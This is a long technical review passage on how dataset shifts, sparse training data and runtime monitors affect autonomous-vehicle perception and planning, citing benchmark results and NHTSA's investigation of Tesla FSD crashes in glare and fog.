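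In three dimensions, small errors in size multiply. If a predicted box lies entirely inside the true one but is 12% too small in length, width and height, its IoU is 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88, or 0.68, and the car counts as missed. Comparing the boxes from above ignores height, so the IoU rises to 0.77 and the car counts as found. This helps explain why the KITTI detector scored 45.2% on Waymo when Wang and colleagues compared the boxes from above.

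Cars differ in size between the two countries. At the time, the best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup truck about 5 metres long, while Germany's best-selling car was about 4 metres long. A lidar sees only the near side of a car, so the detector has to estimate the hidden part from the cars in its training data. The team tested this explanation by correcting the size of each detected car's box without changing its position or direction, which raised the score on Waymo from 11.9% to 77.1%.

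Nobody has the true size of every car in service, so the team also tried two practical remedies. In one, they enlarged the cars in the German training scenes, both the boxes and the lidar points inside them, by the average difference in size, and then continued training. This needs no labels from the target, because average sizes are available from sales or registration records. In the other, they continued training on ten labelled scenes from the target. The table gives average precision, in per cent, for fully visible cars within 30 metres, using the detector first trained on KITTI. The last column is for a detector trained on the target.

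| Test dataset | No remedy | Training cars resized | Ten target scenes | True sizes supplied | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | 27.7 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 65.7 | 57.8 |
| nuScenes | 13.3 | 23.9 | 21.7 | 33.5 | 38.1 |
| Waymo | 11.9 | 53.3 | 70.9 | 77.1 | 85.3 |

Resizing the cars closed between 43% and 68% of the performance gap with a detector trained on the target dataset. Using ten labelled scenes worked much better than resizing for Waymo, but slightly worse for nuScenes. Both remedies take little work compared with collecting a new dataset.

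Adding the average size difference to each predicted box cut the score of a Waymo detector on KITTI from 13.1% to 3.9%. The detector had already adjusted its boxes slightly to the smaller German cars, so the full correction made them too small.

The remedies helped less with distant cars. Within 30 metres, ten labelled scenes closed 82% of the gap on Waymo, even with partly hidden cars included. Between 50 and 70 metres, they closed only 42%. Detecting distant cars matters more at higher speeds, because the vehicle needs more room to stop.

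The danger of a size error depends on where the error falls, which the benchmark score does not account for. When a car follows a truck, an error in the truck's length does no harm if the car's detector places the rear bumper correctly. If the detector instead centres the bounding box correctly but makes it a metre too short, the bumper appears half a metre further away than it is.

Aircraft could face a similar problem. Suppose a vision-based landing aid estimates distance from how wide the runway looks, and all its training runways were 45 metres wide. On approach to a 30-metre runway, it would overestimate the distance by 50%. Developers could correct this with a database of runway widths, much as Wang and colleagues used average car sizes.

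### Changes of sensor

The five datasets also differ in their sensors. Waymo has about ten times as many lidar points per car as nuScenes. The detector trained on the sparse nuScenes data still scored 89.0% on Lyft when the team compared boxes from above, close to the 90.2% scored by the detector trained on Lyft. It scored only 73.4% on nuScenes. Wang and colleagues conclude that a good sensor matters more in testing than in training. A company might therefore gain more from putting a better lidar on the vehicle than from recording its training routes again.

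But comparing whole datasets cannot isolate the effect of the sensor, because the streets, weather and labelling rules also change. Researchers would have to drive two lidars down the same street at the same time to do that.

Training on several sensors may reduce the problem. Sanchez and colleagues found that detectors trained on a single lidar source generalised poorly, and that combining several sources improved generalisation by more than 10% (cited in Zhou, Sattari and colleagues, 2026, *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving*).

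### Pedestrians of different sizes and appearance

Wang and colleagues reported results only for cars, but a detector could also learn the typical size of a pedestrian. If most of its training examples are adults, it may be less reliable for children. Comparing miss rates alone would not prove this, because a child also covers fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance.

Testers can separate the two causes by comparing children and adults who appear equally tall in the image. A child 1.1 metres tall at 20 metres looks as tall as an adult of 1.76 metres at 32 metres. If the detector misses more of the children in such pairs, image height cannot be the reason, and a shortage of children in the training data becomes a more likely one. Collecting more images of children would then probably help. If the miss rates match, a camera with a higher resolution might help more.

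The same method applies to skin colour, clothing and wheelchairs. To test whether a detector misses more people with darker skin, researchers have to compare people in similar light, at similar distances and against similar backgrounds. Otherwise, if one group appears more often at night, a difference in lighting would look like a difference between people. The number of people in each group also limits what a test can show. If a detector misses 10% of 50 children and 6% of 5,000 adults, it has missed only two more children than it would have at the adult rate.

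### Planners that learn false cues

A planner can fail even in conditions its training data cover if it has learned the wrong reason for an action. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) tested for this in a driving benchmark called NoCrash and identified the "inertia problem", in which a stopped car fails to move off again.

The cause is a bias in ordinary driving data, similar to the false cue of the driver's previous action. Most frames of a stationary car show it waiting, so a model can predict the driver's behaviour well by learning that a stationary car stays stationary, whatever the colour of the traffic light.

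If a model is too reluctant to accelerate, making it more willing to do so may cause it to hit the car in front. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that models trained by imitation also fail to avoid other cars, and argues that developers have to address the two problems together.

More recent planners still show signs of relying on false cues. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) trained a planner on a top-down map of the surroundings, which a network had built from six camera views and which was divided into 10,000 cells. In the CARLA simulator, the planner completed 36.4% of 220 short routes, each with one difficult situation.

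The planner used many distant cells that were irrelevant to the driving task, and seemed to have memorised landmarks. When the team hid the cells furthest to the left and right during the test, without retraining, the planner completed 41.4% of the routes, a gain of only about 11 routes. Chance may explain part of the gain, but a planner that used those cells properly should have driven worse without them.

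The team then retrained the planner with the outer cells hidden and the remaining ones merged into 375 larger blocks. Its success rate rose to 57.4%. Merging them further, into 240 blocks, lowered the rate to 40.9%, presumably because the planner lost details it needed.

An open-loop test, which compares the planned path with a recorded one without letting the model drive, would not have revealed the improvement. The average error was 1.45 metres for the original planner and 1.43 metres for the version with 375 blocks. Holtz and colleagues explain that averaging hides rare but catastrophic mistakes.

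Merging the cells also helped on NAVSIM, a benchmark of real driving data, but by only one point out of 100. NAVSIM may understate the benefit because it scores four-second plans, so errors can't build up over a whole route. But the simulator may overstate it, since its streets could contain landmarks that are unusually easy to memorise.

Holtz and colleagues' final planner completed 72.7% of the routes, more than any earlier system they compared. Red-light violations occurred in 19% of its failed runs, or about one run in 20 overall. In one case, the planner drove through a red light after the pedestrians had finished crossing. It may have learned to go when the crossing clears instead of when the light changes.

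### The case for more driving data

If a model has too few examples of some situations, an obvious remedy is to collect more driving data. The strongest evidence for this remedy comes from the robotaxi company Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used roughly 500,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers to train 84 models to forecast the movements of road users, including the Waymo car itself. The largest model was about 130 times the size of the smallest.

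The models' prediction error fell steadily as training computation increased. According to the team's fitted formulas, the best way to use ten times as much computation is to make the model about 4.3 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as much data. At the same amount of computation, the best driving model was about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model and needed far more examples. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because most driving is routine, so a model needs a great deal of driving data to learn the less common manoeuvres.

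Models trained with more computation also failed less often when driving in simulation. The team adapted the models to follow a route and ran them in 30-second simulations, in which some road users replayed recorded movements and others reacted to the car. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. To compare the models fairly, the team adjusted them all to be about equally assertive.

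This result matters because many earlier studies had found that better predictions did not lead to better driving. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that those studies compared models of different designs, whereas theirs changed only the scale.

However, the failure count includes both collisions and runs in which the car was too slow, so it cannot show how much safer the larger models were. The models also received processed descriptions of the road and its users instead of camera images, so the experiment did not test perception. Because the model and the dataset grew together, the results do not show how much the driving would improve with more data alone.

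*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on up to 4 million recorded driving clips, or about 30,000 hours. The model's average error in predicting the human driver's path was proportional to X^(−0.188), where X is the number of clips. Doubling the data reduced the error by about 12%, and halving the error would take about 40 times as much data.

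In the simulator, Holtz and colleagues found that their planner learned some skills only from larger datasets. For example, it learned to move into slower traffic to let an emergency vehicle pass.

They also found that a planner's type affects how much it gains from more data. A planner that outputs a single best path tends to average the choices in its training data. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path leads straight into it, and more examples of both choices do not help. This type of planner improved more slowly after about 8,000 training scenes. A diffusion planner, which can pick one of several plausible paths, kept improving at the same rate up to the largest dataset.

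### Where the gains diminish

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, measured how quickly the benefit of extra data declines. The NVIDIA team trained a camera-based model on datasets of between 16 and 8,192 hours, then tested how well it predicted the car's position three seconds ahead in areas where it had not been trained. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the average error from 93.6 to 91.2 cm.

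With the error at 16 hours set to about 1, their results fit the formula

error = 0.543 + 1.358x^(−0.396)

where x is the number of hours. The first number is a floor that no amount of similar data would remove. At 8,192 hours the formula gives an error of 0.581, so unlimited data would reduce it by less than 7%. The team estimates that a 1% reduction would take about 4,000 more hours, a 3% reduction 29,000 and a 5% reduction 273,000.

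Even these estimates may be too low. When the team fitted the formula to datasets of up to 2,048 hours, the formula predicted that the model would need 4,793 hours of data to reach an error that actually required 8,192.

The error floor is specific to this model. A version with a larger image network reached the same error with about 3,000 hours of data. A company whose results have stopped improving should therefore try a larger model before paying for more driving data.

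Closed-loop driving stopped improving much earlier. Naumann and colleagues ran their models in a realistic simulator and measured how far each drove on a motorway before leaving the road. The distance rose until the training data reached 256 hours, then levelled off at about 1 km (36 seconds at 100 km/h), although the largest dataset was 32 times as big.

*DriveVLA-W0* (2025) nevertheless cites this study as finding steady gains in closed-loop tests too, which is not what Naumann and colleagues report.

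The models were trained on real camera images but drove in a simulator with computer-generated ones, which may have limited their performance. The team varied the training images to make the models less sensitive to this difference and tried larger planners, but neither helped. They think a likelier cause is the build-up of small steering errors that Ross and Bagnell described, which more recordings of good lane-keeping would not fix. The test covered only two motorway scenarios with little traffic, so other driving skills might still improve with more data.

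In 100 simulated scenes reconstructed from real recordings, Zheng and colleagues found that navigation and efficiency scores kept rising with the amount of data. Safety and comfort scores rose quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 clips. Obedience to traffic rules improved unevenly.

Waymo's more favourable result may be due to its inputs. Its models received the same kind of processed description in the simulator as in training, so they did not face a change in image quality. Waymo also used about 60 times as much data as NVIDIA. No experiment has yet varied these factors separately, so it is unclear which matters most.

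### Collecting the right data

Even a large dataset can lack rare situations. In the NVIDIA dataset, for example, about 3% of the data consists of lane changes, 9% comes from night driving and 5% from roads with snow or ice. If these conditions were independent, its 8,192 hours would contain about one hour of lane changes on snow or ice at night. Doubling the dataset would add about one more such hour, along with more than 7,500 hours of ordinary lane-keeping.

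Adding rare scenes directly is much more efficient. Zheng and colleagues picked two types of scene in which their model did badly, both involving side roads. Doubling the number of these scenes in a dataset of 2 million clips, while keeping its total size the same, reduced the error in those scenes by 9.7% to 16.9%. Quadrupling the number reduced it by 22.8% to 32.9%.

By their formula, quadrupling the dataset would reduce the average error by about 23%. Adding a few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen clips thus reduced error in these scenes as much as adding 6 million ordinary clips would be expected to reduce it in the average scene. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites this finding as evidence that adding rare scenes works better than random sampling.

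The comparison is only approximate because the formula describes an average over all scenes. The gains are also reductions in open-loop error, which other experiments found predicts driving performance poorly. Since the total stayed the same, the rare scenes replaced others, so a developer would need to check that the model had not become worse in other scenes.

Variety seems to matter for other robots too. *DriveVLA-W0* describes a large study by Lin and co-authors of robots that learned from demonstrations. As the researchers added new environments and objects, the robots improved steadily and became better at handling unfamiliar ones.

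If many recordings are redundant, developers could remove some of them with little loss of accuracy. Zhou and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea. Neighbouring cameras on a car often capture the same object, so the dataset contains two labels for it. The team kept the label from the camera with the more complete view and deleted the other. In Argoverse 2, deleting between 4.1% and 8.6% of the labels left average precision close to its original 64%. In a small part of nuScenes, average precision rose by two to four points in three areas where the cameras' views overlap.

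The nuScenes result comes from only ten scenes, so the increase could be due to chance. Deleting the label of an object that is still visible in the image also creates a missing label, so removing the whole image region would be safer. Overlapping views still provide a backup if one camera fails, so none of this means that the vehicle needs fewer cameras.

Developers can also train models on the behaviour of other road users. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the movements of the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around the Waymo car, and then had them predict the car's movements. Ten miles of observed driving helped about as much as two to three miles of driving by Waymo's drivers. This could help in a new city, where local drivers show how people handle its junctions. But all the observations came from Waymo's cars, and footage from roadside cameras or other companies might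 be less useful.

Large fleets provide another source of rare scenes. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Tesla has collected more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving, and that Waymo uses a separate model to pick out poor driving from more than 100 million autonomous miles. An event that happens once in 10 million miles would occur about 900 times in 9 billion, but Tesla would still have to find those events. If neither the driver nor the software reacts to a pedestrian in the dark, nothing may mark the recording as important.

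### Synthetic scenes

Some developers add simulated scenes instead of real ones. Abbaspour and colleagues mention Adver-City, a dataset that recreates dangerous road layouts from real accident reports and adds glare and heavy fog.

Holtz and colleagues wrote a program that generates short simulated routes, each with one traffic situation, and added 8,000 of them to their planner's training data. The planner's success rate rose from 55.3% to 72.7%. The planner was tested in the same simulator, so the gain does not show how much the routes would help on a real road.

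To test whether synthetic scenes help with a rare situation, a developer could train one planner on real recordings alone and another on the same recordings plus the synthetic scenes, then test both on real recordings of that situation. A third planner, trained with an equal number of extra real scenes instead, would show how many synthetic scenes it takes to match one real scene. Wang and colleagues' results suggest first checking simple properties of the simulated world, such as the sizes of its cars. If the simulator contains only compact cars, a planner trained in it may not be prepared for pickup trucks on the road.

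## Whether a system can detect that its data are unreliable

A vehicle that recognises bad or unfamiliar data can slow down, stop or hand over to a person before an error causes harm. Software that checks for such data during operation is called a runtime monitor. A monitor can easily detect that a sensor has stopped sending readings, but it is much harder to tell when a working object detector has missed someone. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested monitors on recorded driving. When set to catch 95% of the lidar frames in which a detector had missed a road user, the best monitor also raised an alarm on 76% of the other frames.

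### Bad sensors, unfamiliar inputs and uncertain models

A monitor may look for a degraded sensor, an out-of-distribution input (one unlike the training data) or an uncertain model. These problems can occur separately. Mud on a camera lens degrades the sensor even on a familiar street. A clean camera may show a horse-drawn carriage, which is out of distribution if the training data contained none. A model may be unsure whether a distant shape is a pedestrian or a post, even when the camera works and the training data contain many examples of both.

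A model can also be confidently wrong about familiar input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a 2025 review from the University of York, illustrates this with a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operational design domain (ODD), while a rare European sign is inside it but appears in too few training images. The developers may also have chosen training settings that gave the best overall score but left the model unable to recognise one sign. A check for unfamiliar input would probably miss this weakness because the sign was in the training data.

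### Checking the sensors

The simplest checks test whether a sensor's readings arrive on time, stay within a possible range and change as the vehicle moves. Software can also measure blur or glare in an image, and Tesla's cars have a detector for degraded camera visibility.

A stricter check predicts the next reading and compares it with the real one. The York review describes a Kalman filter that does this for positioning sensors. The filter predicts the vehicle's next position from its last position and its movement, and estimates the likely size of the error. If the likely error is about 1 metre and the next position fix is 15 metres to the side of the predicted point, the system should reject that fix. But if a spoofer shifts the fixes by only a further 10 cm every second, each one may look plausible, and the estimated position could be 6 metres wrong after a minute.

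Comparing two sensors can reveal a fault that neither would reveal alone. If the lidar reports an object 20 metres ahead and the camera shows an empty road, at least one is wrong. The comparison does not show which one, and it misses the object entirely if fog hides it from both. A third sensor could resolve the disagreement, but Yatbaz and colleagues note that extra sensors used only for monitoring are not always worth their cost.

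### Checking the model

A classifier usually converts its scores for the possible classes into probabilities that add up to 100%. The highest probability is its confidence, and a simple monitor raises an alarm when confidence is low. But the probabilities cover only the classes the model was trained on. A model trained on cars and trucks must divide the 100% between them even when the image shows a dog. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the model may confidently choose "truck" if the dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars. They tested confidence and related scores on 14 image classifiers. Thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

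Low confidence can also mean that a familiar image is ambiguous, such as when it shows objects of several classes. If an object detector misses a pedestrian completely, there may also be no detection whose confidence a monitor could check.

Another method uses the network's features, the numbers into which it converts each image. The monitor raises an alarm if a new image's features are far from those of the training images. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether feature distance could pick out images of dogs. The method did barely better than chance, because training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

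Feature distance can also cause alarms about harmless differences. The York review gives the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling may make its network very uncertain, although the colour is irrelevant to the task. Ignoring irrelevant features would help, but Li and colleagues found that the most useful features varied with the kind of unfamiliar image.

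An ensemble is a group of models, often trained on the same data from different random starting points. If the models disagree about an input, their predictions are probably unreliable. Monte Carlo dropout, a version that needs less computation, runs one model several times with random parts switched off. But models trained on the same data are affected by the same gaps and labelling errors, so they may all make the same mistake. Li and colleagues add that as familiar data accumulate, the models' confidence rises even for unfamiliar inputs. Disagreement then becomes a weaker warning.

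Reconstruction error is the difference between an image and the version that an autoencoder, a type of neural network, rebuilds after compressing it. Because the autoencoder is trained only on the training images, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The pedestrian braking system SMIRK uses this method. However, if the monitor averages the error over the whole image, it can miss a small object. An object of 40 by 40 pixels covers less than 0.1% of an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. The York review reports that reconstruction error is also less accurate near the boundary of the training data. *Anomalies by Synthesis* (2025), a paper on off-road robots, warns that such methods can raise many false alarms.

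Developers can also train a monitor to predict the main model's failures from that model's internal signals. This requires recordings in which they already know where the model failed.

### What a false-alarm rate means on the road

All these methods produce a score, and developers choose the threshold at which it triggers an alarm. To compare monitors, researchers often set the threshold so that each monitor catches 95% of bad inputs, then report the false-alarm rate, which is the share of good inputs that also trigger an alarm. According to *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), this rate is 0 for a perfect monitor and about 95% for an uninformative one. Li and colleagues use a similar name for the share of bad inputs missed when the monitor accepts 95% of good ones, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

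At ten frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame produces one false alarm every two seconds on average, or 1,800 an hour. Reducing this to one an hour would require a rate of about 0.003%.

Most of a monitor's alarms would be false if bad inputs were rare. Suppose one frame in 1,000 is bad, and the monitor catches 95% of bad frames but also flags 5% of good ones. In 100,000 frames, it would flag 95 bad frames and 4,995 good ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be genuine.

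Combining alarms over time reduces how often the system responds to false ones. If false alarms were independent, a system that responded only to three alarms in a row would respond to a false alarm about once every 14 minutes. Errors in neighbouring frames are not independent, so the real improvement would be smaller. Waiting for the third alarm also takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels almost 6 metres.

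A cumulative-sum test keeps a running total that rises when recent errors resemble those expected after a change in conditions and falls when they look normal. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies this test to models that predict the movements of road users. The test took 8.2 steps to raise an alarm when it had an exact description of the new conditions and 12.4 steps when it had none, while the false-alarm rate remained stable. At ten steps a second, these delays would be about 0.8 and 1.2 seconds.

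### Results on driving data

Yatbaz and colleagues used the nuScenes dataset to test their monitors on failures that arose in ordinary driving, not ones that researchers had added. The monitors had to detect frames in which the lidar detector CenterPoint had missed at least one road user in an area 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. A road user also counted as missed if the detector placed them more than 3 metres from their true position. About 15% of the 6,019 test frames contained a miss.

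In the table, the ranking score is the probability that a random frame with a miss scores higher than a random frame without one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Monitor | Ranking score | False-alarm rate when catching 95% of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's highest confidence | 43.6% | 95.7% |
| Feature distance | 61.7% | 87.4% |
| Trained monitor, one frame | 68.6% | 81.8% |
| Trained monitor, four frames | 70.4% | 75.9% |

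Confidence did worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, and so have a higher maximum confidence. Using four frames instead of one helped only slightly.

At this threshold, an alarm from even the best monitor would be weak evidence of a miss. The monitor would flag about 872 of the 918 frames with a miss and about 3,870 of the 5,101 others. A flagged frame would therefore have an 18% chance of containing a miss, compared with 15% for any frame. With a threshold that catches only half the misses, the false-alarm rate falls to 24% and a flagged frame's chance of containing a miss rises to about 27%. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend their monitor only as a supplement to other evidence.

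*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RiskMonitor, which estimates whether an end-to-end planner's path will bring the car within a metre of another road user in the next three seconds. It uses the planner's internal signals and the planner's predictions of where others will go. For the planner UniAD, RiskMonitor's ranking score was 90%, compared with 82% for an ensemble of five planners combined with a hand-written collision rule and 64% for Monte Carlo dropout.

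The team also counted alarms per minute of driving, which is more informative than a rate per frame. With one false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor detected between 34% and 54% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the planner. With one every 30 seconds, it detected between 71% and 84%. Either rate of false alarms would be intolerable if each alarm made the car brake hard. The team could not test a limit of one false alarm an hour, because the test recordings last only 50 minutes in total.

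### Whether the alarm comes in time

If a stationary obstacle is d metres ahead, a car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a must start braking within

(d − v²/2a) / v

seconds. Engineers call this the time-to-brake. Take the car in Salay and colleagues' example, travelling at 40 km/h with a maximum braking rate of 2.86 m/s². If the obstacle is 30 metres away, the car has about 0.76 seconds. A monitor that takes 1.2 seconds to raise an alarm would be too late.

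Even a brief perception failure can leave too little time to react. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes motorway tests in which the system temporarily stopped detecting the vehicle ahead. When this lasted more than 0.4 seconds, emergency braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. At ten frames a second, a monitor would have had only about four frames to notice the problem.

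Yatbaz and colleagues also tested whether a version of their monitor could predict misses in later frames. Its ranking score was 69.7% half a second ahead and 66.8% two and a half seconds ahead. They caution that these scores do not measure warning time. If the detector is already missing a pedestrian and keeps missing them, a monitor that recognises the present miss will appear to predict the later one.

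Earlier results from simulation were more encouraging. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) reports that uncertainty estimates predicted many failures several seconds in advance, with few or no false alarms. According to the paper, the methods would need revision for settings such as urban driving.

Xiong and colleagues tested whether alarms come early enough to prevent crashes by letting RiskMonitor trigger the brakes in a simulator called NeuroNCAP. The simulator recreates recorded scenes and puts another vehicle in the car's way, either stationary or approaching from the side or front. Braking to a standstill after an alarm reduced UniAD's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%, so many of the alarms came in time. But the scenes were designed to be dangerous, so the test does not measure how often the car would stop needlessly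 in normal traffic.

The monitor's own computing time also counts. The York review found that very few papers report it and even fewer consider the worst case, which matters most for safety.

### Whether a monitor has the same gaps as the model

The York review calls out-of-distribution detection a vital part of an autonomous system's safety architecture. A vehicle can use it to recognise when it has left its operational design domain (ODD) and is no longer covered by its safety case, or when it has met conditions inside the ODD that its training data barely cover.

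Li and colleagues object that the usual detectors cannot do this reliably, because they only measure whether the model is unsure or its features are unusual. Adding examples of unfamiliar objects to the training data helps only with objects similar to those examples. In one experiment, they trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines and to put cups and skyscrapers into an extra class for everything else. The classifier correctly put bottles and cans into the extra class but did badly with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. By the same logic, a monitor trained on stray dogs and lost cargo might not recognise a fallen power line.

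Training a model to assign low confidence to unfamiliar objects can make it worse at its main task. In one experiment, this training reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. A car using such a model might detect more unfamiliar objects but miss more pedestrians in fog.

Larger models are better at detecting unfamiliar data, but the problem remains. The York review cites work in which a model trained on images and text picked out unfamiliar images with over 90% accuracy, even when they resembled familiar ones. But the researchers had given the model the names of the unfamiliar classes, which developers cannot do for objects they have not anticipated.

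Driving tests also provide some evidence of shared gaps. Between 11% and 21% of the collisions in Xiong and colleagues' nuScenes tests involved an object that the planner had not detected. At a fixed false-alarm rate, a simpler version of RiskMonitor caught a smaller share of these collisions than of the others. It still caught some, so the planner's internal signals must contain some information about objects missing from its output.

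The York review accepts that detectors may work well on known anomalies and poorly on new ones. A monitor can still be useful, but this limits how much credit it can be given in a safety case. Suppose 80% of anomalies are of known kinds and 20% are new, and a monitor catches 95% of the known kinds and 30% of the new ones. It catches 82% overall, but a test that included only known kinds would give a detection rate of 95%. More than three quarters of the anomalies it misses are new.

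Testers can reduce this problem by keeping whole types of anomaly out of the training data, as *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends. *SENSE-VAD* (2026) does this for driving. Its test data include three types of event absent from the training data, such as a child hidden from view, as well as real clips of people acting erratically near a road. By contrast, *AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) tested eight anomaly detectors on synthetic scenes. It concludes that the methods transfer well to road scenes. Because the scenes were synthetic, however, the results cannot establish how well the methods would work on real roads.

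Li and colleagues' criticism applies less to monitors that do not depend on recognising objects. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a monitor that has its own lidar and can brake the vehicle. It receives only the planned path from the main system and applies fixed rules based on time-to-collision and time-to-brake. A lidar can detect a solid object without identifying it, so a gap in the main detector's training data need not affect this monitor. Fog could still affect its lidar, and the monitor might brake unnecessarily for a drifting plastic bag.

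### What a safe response requires

Slowing down is often the least risky response. If the system knows how far ahead it can detect obstacles reliably, it can choose a speed at which it could stop within that distance. Suppose fog reduces the reliable range to 30 metres, and the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s². Its speed v must satisfy

0.5v + v²/10 ≤ 30

which gives a maximum of 15 m/s, or 54 km/h. An alarm that says only that something is wrong does not provide the range needed for this calculation.

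How strongly a vehicle should respond depends on how likely the alarm is to be genuine. Let p be that probability, L the harm from continuing when the alarm is genuine, and C the harm from responding when it is false. If the response prevents all of L, it is worthwhile when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (C + L)

If a needless emergency stop does half as much harm as ignoring a genuine alarm, stopping is justified only when the chance that the alarm is genuine is above one third. If needless gentle slowing does a hundredth as much harm as ignoring a genuine alarm, a chance of about 1% is enough to justify slowing. An alarm with an 18% chance of being genuine, as in Yatbaz and colleagues' test, would therefore justify slowing but not an emergency stop. However, their monitor flagged more than three quarters of all frames at that threshold, so a car that slowed for every alarm would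 be slow almost all the time.

Stopping can itself be dangerous. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops on a level crossing may be hit by a train. Pulling onto the hard shoulder avoids these dangers, but the car has to find a clear space and check for traffic, perhaps using the same faulty sensor. The vehicle therefore needs a fallback that works without the data it has flagged as unreliable.

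Xiong and colleagues describe work by Pek and co-authors in which software checks each planned path against predictions of other road users' movements. If the path is unsafe, the car follows a path prepared in advance to a standstill. The method depends on accurate predictions, which a planner with unreliable data may not have.

Software can also devise a fallback when the problem occurs. The York review describes FORTRESS, which uses large pretrained models to do this for mobile robots. FORTRESS treats a fallback as safe if it is not close to a known failure, so it could approve a manoeuvre that is dangerous in a way nobody has recorded.

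Aircraft and ships need different responses to unreliable data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies monitoring to vision-based landing. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, but if it receives an alarm early enough, it can abandon the approach and use other instruments. A ship may take minutes to stop and then drift, so it needs an earlier warning than a car. The York review describes a monitor called ODDIT, which predicts a vessel's next state and checks whether that state would be unfamiliar.

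Handing over to a person also takes time. If a driver needs five seconds to understand the situation, a car at 100 km/h travels about 140 metres before they take control, and it must be able to drive itself safely for that distance. Frequent false alarms lead operators to distrust the monitor, according to the York review, and this makes the handover less reliable.

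## What crashes, recalls and investigations show

Official records seldom list faulty data as a cause of a crash. One clear exception is a 2024 crash in which a Waymo robotaxi hit a utility pole, partly because its map did not show the edge of the road. In Tesla crashes that happened in glare or fog, regulators found that the cameras' view had deteriorated, but they have not established whether the training data had a gap. In several other failures, the car detected the hazard but then made a bad decision, so better data might not have helped.

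Most of the American records come from two federal agencies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can order a recall, which for an automated car often means a software update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and states a probable cause, but it cannot force a company to act.

### Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust

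Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. FSD relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added a runtime monitor meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026, it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it had reviewed, FSD's visibility monitor missed common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or warned the driver only immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead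 or never detected it.

NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002). It covers about 3.2 million vehicles and will also include six more recent incidents. The news site Electrek (2026) describes this as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall.

These findings document a defect in the operational data, because the camera images had deteriorated. A gap in the training data is plausible but unproven. In a July 2026 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA investigators asked Tesla for evidence that could help settle the question. They asked how many examples Tesla had used to train, validate and test two versions of the monitor, and how many of those showed fog, glare or airborne dust. They also requested ten random examples of each condition that triggers the monitor, and counts of its correct and false alarms.

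If the monitor had very few dusty scenes in its training data, a coverage gap would be a likely cause. If it had many, Tesla might have set the alarm threshold too high. Investigators also asked about the threshold, including what Tesla had changed since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more. The design of the warning is another possible cause, unrelated to data. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed the chime, which could make a driver slower to react even when the monitor works.

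Tesla started work on an improved monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it.

The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes in which FSD was engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. This is a documented defect in Tesla's crash records, though it doesn't show whether the training data was also defective. Such a defect can also prolong a gap in training data, because developers cannot collect more examples of a failure they have not found.

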